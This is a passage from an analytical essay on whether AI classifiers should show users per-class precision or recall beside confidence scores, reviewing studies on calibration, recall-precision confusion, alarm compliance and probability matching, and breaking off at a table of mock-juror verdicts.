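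In a second experiment, with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared a single estimate of uncertainty with a display of the whole range. The fuller display did not improve accuracy, and neither did changing the type of chart. This somewhat supports the view that one number is enough, although the extra information was about the same case, not the model's record on a class.

Showing confidence can also make decisions worse. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three classifiers, which were worse than people, about as good, and better. Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% for the best classifier, cut them by 23% for the worst, and had no significant effect for the middle one. If people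 would otherwise have been right 75% of the time, they would be right about 77% of the time with the best classifier and 70% with the worst.

People also changed their answers more often when they saw the worst classifier's confidence, and less often when they saw the best one's. The worst classifier's scores were the least well calibrated. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that these scores misled people, but say their results can't separate poor calibration from poor accuracy. With confidence switched on, people also saw shading for every class the model scored as plausible, so they learned its second and third choices as well as its confidence in the first.

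### How good the score has to be

If bad scores do harm, calibration should matter, and two recent studies tested this. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles and could revise each answer after seeing advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was correct for half the puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice on the eight puzzles with what the researchers call calibrated confidence, and by 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated confidence.

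These figures overstate what a developer could gain from calibration, because the study counts an item as calibrated if the system was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. A model calibrated in the ordinary sense is still wrong on one in five of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, and the study would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. No developer can remove them all by adjusting scores. The calibrated and miscalibrated items were also different puzzles, shown to everyone in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result. The experiment does show that people respond strongly to stated confidence, as they tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject correct advice given with low confidence.

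*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested calibration in the ordinary sense. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated whether they would approve a loan before and after seeing the model's forecast of repayment. Each person saw one of five versions of the forecasts. Calibrating the model reduced its average error from about 9 points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 points to under 1 for loans. But people didn't trust the calibrated forecasts more than the original ones or follow them more closely.

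That is less surprising than it sounds, because each participant saw only 20 cases, too few for anyone to detect an average error of 6 or 9 points. People's decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when the researchers added a correction from prospect theory, according to which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If a stated 90% feels like 80%, the correction shows 90% when the true chance is 80%. The study doesn't report how many decisions were right. The correction also creates a problem for the case for confidence alone, because precision was redundant only while the displayed number matched the real chance.

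Confidence can also be perfectly calibrated without separating the predictions to follow from those to question. This would happen if a model gave 75% confidence to every prediction in the class with 75% precision. The model would lack metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Beyond Accuracy* measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which predictions are right, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

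The original scores in that class, 95% for half the predictions and 55% for the rest, have a sensitivity of 0.77. A score of 75% for every prediction has a sensitivity of 0.5. Precision is the same for every prediction in a class, so a user who gives it weight loses some of the benefit of confidence.

The paper's experiment suggests that this benefit can be large. Its 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and chose the most common of four colours, first alone and then with a model's answer and confidence. They did this 100 times and found out the correct answer each time.

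| Model's accuracy | Model's sensitivity | People's accuracy before help | People's accuracy after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When confidence was uninformative, people ended up about as accurate as the model. As sensitivity rose, meaning that confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, people did better than they or the model could alone. A model that was right only 55% of the time helped them more than three models that were right 66% of the time. A sensitivity of 0.99 is an extreme case, in which confidence almost reveals whether the answer is right. The experiment compared better confidence scores with worse ones but had no group without scores, so it didn't test whether showing confidence helps at all.

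*Beyond Accuracy* says that developers can often fix calibration after training, but improving sensitivity usually means changing the model or how it learns. Correcting confidence separately for each class is a partial exception, since it can raise sensitivity without retraining. All 1,000 predictions in the earlier table had 80% confidence, so their sensitivity was 0.5. Replacing that score with 86% for "no" and 56% for "yes" raises sensitivity to 0.65, because predictions from the more reliable class now rank above those from the less reliable one. A user could get the same help from the two precision figures, but only by ignoring the 80% beside them.

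### Users with information of their own

The argument so far has treated the model's score as the only evidence about a case, but organisations often keep a person in charge because that person knows things the model doesn't. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that when the person has such knowledge, even a perfectly calibrated score can lead a sensible person to miss the best decisions.

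By a sensible person they mean one whose decisions move in the same direction as the evidence. An adjuster who investigates a claim when the model gives it a 60% chance of fraud would also investigate if the model said 80% and nothing else changed. The trouble is that calibration holds on average over everything the adjuster might know. It can fail among the cases where the adjuster has a particular hunch. Suppose the model flags 200 claims:

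| Model's probability of fraud | Adjuster's own suspicion | Claims | Frauds | Share that are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Low | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 60% | High | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | Low | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 80% | High | 80 | 72 | 90% |

The model is calibrated, since 60 of the 100 claims scored at 60% are frauds, and so are 80 of the 100 scored at 80%. The adjuster's hunches are useful too, because fraud is more common among the claims that seem suspicious. But when the adjuster's suspicion is low, claims scored at 80% are less likely to be frauds than claims scored at 60%. This could happen if high scores usually came from odd-looking invoices, and the adjuster sometimes knew of an innocent reason why an invoice looked odd.

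The best policy is to investigate every claim except the 20 in the third row. This gives the right decision on 144 of the 200 claims, but an adjuster would have to learn that, when a claim seems innocent, a higher score is a reason not to investigate. Few people would try such a rule, so the best a sensible adjuster can do is investigate everything and be right on 140.

The theorem states that infinitely many situations like this exist, even when the person's own confidence is a good guide. They can arise even if the model's score is the true probability given everything the model can see. The theorem doesn't establish how common such situations are or how much harm they do. In the invented example, there are four more wrong decisions in 200.

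Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if this reversal never happens, meaning that the chance of fraud doesn't fall when the score rises and the person's own suspicion stays the same or rises. They prove that with a perfectly aligned score some sensible policy is also the best one, and that small departures from alignment cause correspondingly small losses. One way to align a score is to calibrate it separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The model would then show 60% in the first two rows, 40% in the third and 90% in the fourth, and the adjuster could simply follow it.

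This extends the correction by class and requires more data. The adjuster would have to record a hunch before seeing each score, and the developer would need enough past hunches with known outcomes to calibrate each level. The paper's evidence that alignment helps is tentative. Across four tasks in which people had a classifier's help, it found better decisions where the scores were aligned, but the tasks may have differed in other ways.

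The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on ordinary calibration, but it does not support class-level rates. All 200 claims in the table are fraud flags, and the precision for fraud is 70% in every row. Seeing that figure would not help an adjuster discover that the third row is the one to leave alone.

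## The case that recall is the wrong number to show

The arguments so far have mostly treated a class-level rate as precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct. There is a further objection to recall, which applies even if showing precision beside a confidence score would be welcome. Recall is the share of cases in a class that the model correctly identifies, but the user doesn't know which cases belong to the class. An insurance adjuster, for example, needs a classifier because they don't already know which claims are fraudulent. Anyone who sees recall beside a prediction is therefore likely to mistake it for the chance that the prediction is right.

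### How far recall can be from precision

Knowing a class's recall narrows down its precision very little. The insurer's model has 60% recall for fraud, and 10% of claims are fraudulent. Given only those two facts, the precision of its fraud flags could be anything from 6% to 100%, depending on how many honest claims the model also flags. To find the precision, an adjuster would also need the recall for honest claims, and would then have to combine all three numbers using Bayes' theorem.

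Recall and precision also tend to move in opposite directions. A developer can usually make a classifier more or less cautious by changing its threshold, the probability of fraud at which it flags a claim. Suppose two developers set different thresholds for the same 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent:

| Threshold | Claims flagged | Frauds among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
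| High | 20 | 19 | 19% | 95% |
| Low | 500 | 95 | 95% | 19% |

An adjuster who mistook recall for the chance that a flag is correct would dismiss most of the first model's flags, although 19 out of 20 are correct, and accept nearly all of the second model's, although four out of five are false. The adjuster would probably do better if shown no class-level rate.

Precision is also closer to what users ask for. In interviews for *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* (Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, 2019), people who use classifiers particularly wanted to know how many errors to expect in the results in front of them, such as how many of the items a classifier had put in one class belonged to another.

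### The same mistake with medical tests

Doctors call a test's recall its sensitivity, and its precision its positive predictive value. Suppose that 1% of the women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, and that a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result to 10% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of having cancer, or about 7%. If she mistakes the test's sensitivity for that chance, she will think it is 80%.

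Medical tests and classifiers pose the same problem because the results of both can be summarized in the same table of four counts. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* (Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues, 2021) uses this table to link problems from several fields. Evidence about how people read test results is therefore relevant to how they would read recall.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, cite earlier research in which patients, journalists and physicians all had trouble drawing conclusions from health statistics and did not realize it. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Khan and colleagues, on a mammography problem much like the one above, in which people made more mistakes about the denominator of a rate than about its numerator. Mistaking recall for precision is a mistake about the denominator, because the two rates have the same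 numerator.

One remedy is to give counts of cases instead of percentages, as in the screening example. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. Cao and colleagues report that earlier research found they can reduce base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. Counts probably help because they show the denominator.

Stating recall as counts makes it clearer but no more useful to someone judging a prediction. "Of the 10 women with cancer, 8 test positive" gives recall, or sensitivity, as a natural frequency, but it doesn't tell a woman with a positive result how worried to be. For that she needs the test's precision, which is the share of women with positive results who have cancer, here 8 of 107.

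Cao and colleagues tested expressing confidence as a frequency with 50 people, who judged whether photographs of skin showed cancer. Participants gave a first answer, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. One group saw no confidence score, one saw a calibrated percentage, and one saw an uncalibrated percentage. The fourth group read a sentence saying, for example, that in 100 cases like this one, the model would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The second half of that sentence has the form of precision, because it gives the share of the model's benign predictions that are correct.

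Among people who had disagreed with the model, only those who read the sentence switched more often as the model's confidence rose (p < 0.001). However, the sentence didn't stop them from following bad advice. They switched to a wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 for people who saw no confidence score, and the difference was not significant.

The sentence may have worked partly by exaggerating differences in confidence, because it uses the confidence twice. At 72% confidence, it gives a total of 72 cases, of which about 72% are correct. On the same pattern, about 36 of 60 cases would be correct at 60% confidence, and about 90 of 95 at 95% confidence. Someone who looked only at the number of correct cases would see it rise from 36 to 90, a much larger change than the rise in confidence from 60% to 95%.

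The experiment is also a reason to doubt that users would adjust a recall figure for prevalence on their own. Participants had learned in training that about 20% of cases were cancer, yet 59% of their first answers were "cancer". Cao and colleagues attribute this to fear of missing a cancer. That is a sensible reason to err towards answering "cancer", so the participants may have understood the rate and chosen to be careful.

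### Displays of a classifier's errors

Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues observed users mistaking recall for precision. They watched 18 people answer questions about a classifier's errors while thinking aloud. Six people worked in machine learning, six had mathematical training but no background in machine learning, and six had neither. Each person used one of three displays: a confusion matrix, a bar chart the researchers designed, or a ROC curve. A ROC curve plots recall for one class, also called the "true positive rate", against the false positive rate at different thresholds.

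The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the model predicts as positive. People who used the curve mistook it for precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, because the "positive" in "true positive" refers to the class the model predicted. Participants could reread an explanation of the formulas at any time, and all but one of those who used the curve went back to the formulas many times.

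Only six people used the curve, and there is no count of how many made this mistake, so it's unclear how common it is. The study does show that people can still make it after an explanation. Ten of the 18 participants, including some from every group, had a related difficulty keeping track of which class an error belonged to and which class the model had assigned it. One participant who worked with classifiers every day couldn't remember the formula for accuracy, the only measure clients ever asked about.

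*Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) found similar trouble among lay people. The researchers asked 7 interviewees and 102 survey participants what made it hard to read a confusion matrix for an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Almost everyone struggled with terms such as "false positive". In the survey, 54% were also confused about which way to read the table. One interviewee asked the researchers to mark which class was the starting point and which the end point.

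Shen and colleagues then gave 483 people one of several displays and 11 questions. Two of the questions differed only in direction. One asked what percentage of the people who did not reoffend had a high-risk label, which is 100% minus the recall for people who did not reoffend. The other asked what percentage of the people with a high-risk label did not reoffend, which is 100% minus the precision of that label. Both belonged to the second of three groups of questions. The percentages below come from dividing each group's average score by its number of questions:

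| Questions | Standard matrix | Matrix with plain labels | Flow chart with plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a single count (4) | 69% | 90% | 92% |
| Comparing counts and working out percentages (4) | 66% | 72% | 79% |
| Predicting the label of a new defendant (3) | 42% | 58% | 69% |

Plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" in place of "positive", greatly helped people find single counts but made no significant difference on the group of questions that included the two percentages. People scored better on those questions with a flow chart, which had arrows from the model's label to what the person later did, than with the plainly labelled matrix. Shen and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two percentages, so we can't tell from their results how often people swapped them. The pattern suggests that people who understand every label in a table may still divide by the wrong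 total.

The third group of questions, which people found hardest, also started from the true class. To ask one about a new case, the researchers had to describe a defendant "who we already know will not re-offend". A judge never knows this when the algorithm gives its prediction. Even with the flow chart, people got about three in ten of these questions wrong.

A designer could avoid choosing between recall and precision by showing all four counts and letting users work out either one, but these results suggest that many users would fail to do so. Reading one sentence that gives the precision of the prediction on the screen would be much easier for them.

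### The wording in the salary experiment

The salary experiment contains the same confusion. Papantonis and Belle call its two class-level rates recall, but the sentences on the screen began "When the model predicts", so they presented the 59% for "More than 100K" and the 91% for "Less than 100K" as precision. To describe recall, the first sentence would need to say something like "Of the people who earn more than $100,000, the model correctly identifies 59%."

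The paper's argument for showing the rate also relies on precision, because its example is a class whose predictions are correct only half the time. When Papantonis and Belle discuss their results, they again treat the 91% as the model's success rate when it predicts "Less than 100K". But in the journal version, published two years after the preprint, they still call the figures recall and list precision among the measures they would like future studies to explore.

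So either the figures are recalls and the screen described them wrongly, or they are precisions and the paper mislabels them. The published totals fit both readings fairly well. The share of people in the higher class of the Adult data set is usually given as about 24%, though Papantonis and Belle don't report it. If the figures are recalls, that share implies an overall accuracy of 83%, close to the reported 82%. If the figures are precisions, an accuracy of 82% implies that 23% of people are in the higher class, close to the usual 24%.

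Over the whole data set, the confusion would have done little harm. The model's recall is 59% for "More" and 91% for "Less", and 24% of people are high earners, so its precision is about 67% for "More" and 88% for "Less". Participants would have underestimated the "More" predictions, but they would have been right to trust the "Less" predictions more.

### The same figures when the classes are equally common

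Half the profiles in the main trials were of people who earned more than $100,000, compared with about a quarter in the census data set, and this changes precision a great deal. Papantonis and Belle don't calculate the effect. The figures below are calculated from their published rates, assuming that the model's recall for each class was the same on the trial profiles.

Suppose first that 59% and 91% are recalls. Among 100 high earners and 100 low earners, the model predicts "More" for 59 of the high earners and 9 of the low earners, so 59 of its 68 "More" predictions are right, or 87%. It predicts "Less" for the other 41 high earners and 91 low earners, so 91 of its 132 "Less" predictions are right, or 69%. The "More" predictions are now the more reliable ones.

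If the figures are precisions, the calculation needs one more step, which is to work out the recalls. For every 1,000 people in the data set, an accuracy of 82% implies the following counts:

| | Truly more | Truly less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts "More" | 166 | 115 | 281 |
| Model predicts "Less" | 65 | 654 | 719 |
| Total | 231 | 769 | 1,000 |

Recall is therefore 166 out of 231, or 72%, for high earners and 654 out of 769, or 85%, for low earners. With equal numbers of each, precision becomes 83% for "More" and 75% for "Less". The order reverses again, though by a smaller margin:

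| If the displayed figures are | Prediction | Displayed | Precision over the data set | Precision with even classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | More than 100K | 59% | 67% | 87% |
| Recalls | Less than 100K | 91% | 88% | 69% |
| Precisions | More than 100K | 59% | 59% | 83% |
| Precisions | Less than 100K | 91% | 91% | 75% |

The reversal follows from a general rule. Write r for the recall of high earners and s for the recall of low earners. When the two classes are equally common, the precision of "More" is higher than the precision of "Less" exactly when

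(s − r) × (r + s − 1) > 0.

The first bracket is positive whenever the model recognises a smaller share of the high earners than of the low earners, and the second is positive for any model that does better than guessing. So with two equally common classes, the class with the lower recall always has the higher precision. A model that misses many high earners rarely predicts "More", and it is usually right when it does. The high earners it misses are all among its "Less" predictions.

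The exact percentages are right only if the selected profiles kept the model's recall for each class, and Papantonis and Belle don't publish the figures that would confirm this. Selecting profiles by difficulty and confidence, and holding accuracy at 75%, could easily have changed those recalls. The reversal requires only that the model still recognised a smaller share of the high earners than of the low earners. With even classes, this is the same as predicting "Less" more often than "More", so a count of the two predictions in the trials would show whether the reversal happened.

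Two published figures fit the reversal, though neither is strong evidence. If the classes are equal in size, recalls of 91% and 59% give an accuracy of exactly 75%, which matches the trials. On the other reading, the accuracy would have been about 78%. But the researchers chose the 75% deliberately, and many other pairs of recalls would produce it.

The other figure comes from the group that also saw explanations. When its members switched to a "More" prediction, they were right 80% of the time, compared with the 59% shown on their screens. If the 80% covers all of the group's switches to "More", its switches to "Less" must have been right less than 59% of the time, since 59% was also the average for all its switches. Papantonis and Belle think the explanations raised the 80% figure by helping people pick out the "More" predictions with sound reasons behind them. A higher precision for "More"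 would produce the same result without any help from the explanations. Chance could also account for much of the result, since the whole group made only about 41 switches.

If the order reversed, the display misled participants about which prediction to trust. The group shown class rates readily switched to "Less" and was reluctant to switch to "More", so in these trials it would have been favouring the weaker prediction.

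### Where recall is the right number

Showing precision would not have helped those participants. On the second reading, 59% and 91% were the correct precisions for the census data but wrong for the trials. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues warn more generally that error estimates based on precision-like rates are biased if the mix of classes differs between the test set and the cases that users see. Recall has the advantage here because it stays the same when only prevalence changes.

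That makes recall useful to developers but a poor figure to show users. A developer who knows the recall of each class can work out the precision for any office that can estimate its own prevalence, and can show users that instead. In the salary experiment, this would have meant replacing the 59% and 91% with precision figures for a task in which half the people were high earners. The calculation still assumes that new cases within each class resemble the test cases.

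Recall is also the right figure for the head of the fraud department, who wants to know how much fraud is getting through and may ask staff to recheck the claims that the model called honest. The model misses 40% of frauds whatever the prevalence, but the work needed to find them varies enormously, as this table shows for the insurer's recalls of 60% for fraud and 95% for honest claims:

| Prevalence of fraud | Frauds missed per 1,000 claims | Claims called honest | Claims to recheck per fraud found |
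|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 939 | 117 |
| 10% | 40 | 895 | 22 |
| 50% | 200 | 675 | 3 |

At 2% prevalence, staff would have to reopen 117 claims to find each missed fraud, and the department head might reasonably decide to let those frauds go. At 50%, they would find one in every three or four claims they reopened. Recall is the same in every row, so the department head also needs the precision of the "honest" verdicts to work out how many claims staff would have to reopen for each fraud they find.

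## What people do when told how often each kind of answer is right

People shown the precision of each class might use it badly, even if it is calculated for the mix of cases they will actually see. The salary experiment can't show whether they would, because its figures were probably wrong for the trials. The closest evidence comes from research on alarms and other automated aids. An alarm is a classifier with two classes, danger and no danger, and an operator decides how to respond to each answer.

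Most of the aids in this research showed no confidence for individual cases. One alarm sounds like any other, so the operator's best guide to whether an alarm is true is the share of alarms that are. The experiments therefore show how people use precision alone, not how they use it alongside a confidence score. Likelihood alarms are an exception because they have several levels that indicate how likely each alarm is to be true. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared three- and four-level versions with an ordinary alarm, and note that the extra information can make operators' decisions more accurate. This supports showing something like confidence, but it doesn't show whether a class-level rate helps.

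### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means doing nothing while it is silent. An adjuster who investigates a flagged claim is complying, and one who pays an unflagged claim without looking at it is relying. Reliance in this sense is narrower than adopting the model's prediction whatever it is, which covers both behaviours.

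*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) credits the distinction to Meyer, who argued that compliance should depend on the precision of alarms, which this field calls the positive predictive value. Meyer argued that narrow reliance should depend instead on the precision of silence, or negative predictive value, which is the share of silent cases where nothing is wrong.

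The insurer's model has a precision of 57% for fraud flags and 96% for "honest" verdicts. If it flagged another 100 honest claims by mistake, precision would fall to 29% for the flags but only to 95% for the "honest" verdicts. An adjuster would then have good reason to doubt the flags, but could trust the "honest" verdicts almost as much as before.

*Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) examined the idea in two experiments. Participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching for system faults, with help from an imperfect aid. The results broadly supported a model in which false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce narrow reliance. A related drone experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, compared two aids that were both 60% reliable,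 one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. A pilot who knew only the overall accuracy couldn't tell whether to be wary when the aid raised an alarm or when it stayed silent.

Manzey and colleagues cite several experiments in which false alarms affected both compliance (acting on an alarm) and narrow reliance (trusting the absence of one). If a displayed figure had the same effect, telling an adjuster that 43% of fraud flags are false could make them recheck "honest" verdicts that are nearly always right.

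### Aids that tell soldiers who is a friend

Combat identification aids are a useful test because their two answers differ greatly in reliability. A device on a soldier's gun sends a signal, and a reply from a transponder on the other person's helmet identifies them as a friend. If no reply comes, the aid labels the person "unknown", and they might be an enemy, a neutral person or a friend.

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) on such an aid. The aid's "friend" answers were always correct, but its "unknown" answers could be wrong. Only half the participants were told the precision of the "unknown" answers. Du and colleagues report that this information had a positive effect on participants' trust and reliance.

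Knowing what proportion of people labelled "unknown" are enemies could help a soldier decide whether to fire. If nine in ten are, a soldier who can't make out a uniform has some reason to fire. If only six in ten are, firing would hit someone harmless four times in ten. The soldier should adjust their response bias, meaning their readiness to fire when the evidence is unclear, but needs some idea of this proportion to do so sensibly.

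The way the figure is displayed also matters. In a follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared four displays of the aid's precision. They showed it as a pie chart or as a pattern called a random mesh, either integrated with the other information or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately, and were better at telling targets apart, when the display was integrated rather than separate and when it used the mesh rather than the pie chart. All four displays gave the same information about precision, so showing people a figure evidently isn't enough for them to get its full benefit.

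Not every such display has helped. Du and colleagues also describe a study by Fletcher and colleagues (2017) in which people looked for targets in simulated sonar returns. Rings showed how likely a return was to have come from a real target, but they didn't seem to help people tell targets from noise.

### Precision compared with recall and overall accuracy

Du and colleagues ran their own experiment to find out which figure works best. Sixty people used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair and also looked for threats in photographs taken by simulated drones. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. An imperfect detector either announced "Danger" or stayed silent, so participants had to decide when to believe it and when to spend time checking the photographs themselves.

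The researchers compared three ways of describing the detector:

| Figure shown | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Overall rate | The share of all the detector's answers that are right |
| Predictive values | The precision of "Danger" and the precision of silence |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | The recall of threats and the recall of safe scenes |

People who saw precision or the overall rate relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than people who saw recall. Du and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid showing hit and correct rejection rates directly, because people can't use them without also considering how common threats are. People's behavior therefore supports the objection to recall, as do their answers to questions about a table.

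Du and colleagues also predicted that precision would help more than the overall rate, because it separates the two kinds of answer, but their summary of the results reports the same advantage over recall for both figures. The experiment is good evidence that precision helps more than recall, but it doesn't establish that people gain from a separate figure for each class. It compared the three displays only with one another, so it can't show how much any of them improves on showing no figure.

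### Following the better option or matching the figure

Even someone who understands precision perfectly has to decide how to act on it. If 70% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, a person will be right most often by acting on every alarm. Many people instead act on about 70% of them, which is called probability matching.

Matching costs more than it seems to. Out of 100 alarms, someone who matches acts on 70, of which 49 are true, and ignores 30, of which 9 are false. They are right 58 times, compared with 70 times for someone who acts on every alarm. In general, if p is the share of alarms that are true,

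share correct when matching = p² + (1 − p)²

share correct with the better option every time = p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

The gap is zero when p is 50% or 100% and is widest, at 12.5 percentage points, when p is 75% or 25%.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students did arithmetic for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked containers of the plant's product. When the alarm sounded, the students could send the container for rework or let it pass, but they couldn't check whether it was faulty. They earned two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, and their pay increased with their points.

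The alarm system had the same recall for all five groups, detecting 80% of faulty containers and passing 60% of good ones. But the researchers varied the prevalence of faults between groups from about 5% to 82%, which moved the precision of alarms from 10% to 90%. The right response to an alarm therefore ranged from ignoring it to acting on it.

To learn the precision, participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer for every wrong decision. They then estimated how often the system was right and wrong, and most estimates were close, before the researchers showed them a table of the true counts. Every group received this help, so the experiment shows how people act when they know the precision but doesn't measure the effect of telling them.

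On average, people appeared to match. They acted on few alarms when few were true, on more as precision rose, and on almost all at 70% and 90%. But the averages concealed two kinds of people. By the second half of the experiment, 35 of the 56 gave the same response to at least 90% of alarms. The other 21 mixed their responses, and usually acted on a larger share of alarms than were true. The table shows what that would cost them per 100 alarms. The numbers of correct decisions are calculated, on the assumption that people chose at random which alarms to act on:

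| Alarms that were true | Correct with the better option every time | Correct with exact matching | Alarms acted on by people who mixed | Correct at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 82 | 20% | 74 |
| 30% | 70 | 58 | 47% | 51 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 66% | 50 |
| 70% | 70 | 58 | 84% | 64 |

When 30% of alarms were true, people who responded to some alarms and ignored others would have been right only slightly more often than by tossing a coin. They could have been right 70% of the time by ignoring every alarm. Nobody mixed their responses this way in the group whose alarms were 90% true.

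Behaviour depended heavily on precision, the share of alarms that were true. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 people acted on nearly all of them, and the other five acted on some and ignored others. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 people ignored nearly all of them, 16 responded to some, and three acted on nearly all, including one in the group where nine alarms in ten were false. Manzey and colleagues suspect that the people who mixed their responses were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether, and compromised by responding about as often as the alarms were true.

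This reluctance makes sense when a miss costs more than a false alarm. If a missed fraud costs an insurer ten times as much as a needless investigation, an adjuster should investigate every flag even when only 10% are correct. But if the adjuster cannot tell true flags from false ones, investigating either all of them or none is always at least as good as investigating a random fifth, whatever the costs.

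An earlier alarm study by Bliss and colleagues (1995) found much more matching. Manzey and colleagues report that most of its participants matched when 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true, and only about 10% chose the better option every time. The share of people who match evidently varies a good deal between experiments, so designers can't assume that users who are given a correct figure will respond to it in the best way.

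In the salary experiment, people who saw class rates switched more readily to "Less than 100K" than to "More than 100K". These switching rates are group averages, so they could mean that each person weighed the figures case by case, or that some people always followed the model and others rarely did.

People were more reluctant to stop trusting silences than alarms. In the group where 90% of alarms were true, faults were so common that only 41% of silences were correct. Acting on every silence would have been right 59% of the time, but only two of the ten participants did so. In the three groups where at least 86% of silences were correct, everyone trusted them, even though only 10% to 50% of alarms were true. This fits the idea that people respond to alarms based on how often alarms are correct, and to silences based on how often silences are correct. There was no sign that false alarms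 made people doubt the silences.

### When people can check for themselves

Participants in the first experiment couldn't look at the evidence themselves, as an adjuster can by opening the file. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check any container to see for certain whether it was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic task that also earned them points.

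Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90% precision, meaning that 90% of alarms were true. How often people checked didn't differ significantly from 10% to 70% precision. The researchers had expected people to check most at 50%, when an alarm leaves the most doubt, and less as precision moved towards 10% or 90%.

A rough calculation suggests that people with the least reliable alarms checked too much. Preventing a mistake gains four points, because the person earns two instead of losing two. If people would otherwise ignore the alarms, a check gains 0.4 points on average when 10% of alarms are true and two points when 50% are. In the first experiment, people with fairly unreliable alarms completed about 75 sums in 13 minutes, at 1.5 points each, so they could earn a little over one point in the eight seconds a check takes. Checking was therefore worthwhile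 at 50% precision but not at 10%.

The same calculation gives 0.4 points when 90% of alarms are true, because acting on every alarm is then wrong one time in ten. Yet people in that group mostly acted without checking. They accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, while people with the least reliable alarms spent time avoiding a 10% risk of passing a faulty one, although both mistakes lost the same number of points.

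Checking did make decisions more accurate where alarms were poor:

| Alarms that were true | Correct decisions after alarms | Correct with the better option and no checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 90% |
| 30% | 95% | 70% |
| 70% | 82% | 70% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% |

People with the best alarms did slightly worse than they would have by acting on every alarm. A check always revealed the right answer, and acting without one was wrong only when the alarm was false, so they must have failed to act on some true alarms. The other groups gained accuracy but completed fewer sums. Among people whose alarms were true half the time or less, those who could check completed about 61 sums on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

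A third experiment, with 60 students, raised the time for a full check to about 14 seconds. The pattern hardly changed, and only three people ignored more than 80% of alarms. In a fourth experiment, extra work did affect how people responded. So if an insurer tells its adjusters that few fraud flags are correct, they may still investigate nearly every flag as long as they have time. The figure may make more difference when they are busy.

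At higher levels, the precision of silences affected whether people checked. When they could check, people trusted silences significantly more if 98% were correct than if 93% were, but the same difference had no visible effect when they couldn't check. If slightly more of the "honest" verdicts were on fraudulent claims, an adjuster might recheck more often.

### Error rates shown to mock jurors

Medical researchers often express precision as an error rate, which is 100% minus the precision. They call the share of positive results that are wrong the false discovery rate, and the share of negative results that are wrong the false omission rate. The insurer's fraud flags have a false discovery rate of 43%, and its "honest" verdicts have a false omission rate of about 4.5%.

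A team that included Michael Bernstein of Brown University gave such rates to mock jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The jurors' decisions, as given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, depended both on what the AI tool had found and on whether they knew its error rate:

| AI tool's result | Error rate given to jurors | Jurors who sided with the patient |
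|---|---|---|
| No AI tool used | None | 56.3% |
| Missed the bleed | None | 50% |
| Missed the bleed | False omission rate of 1% | 34% |
| Found the bleed | None | 72.9% |
| Found the bleed | False discovery rate | 48.8% |

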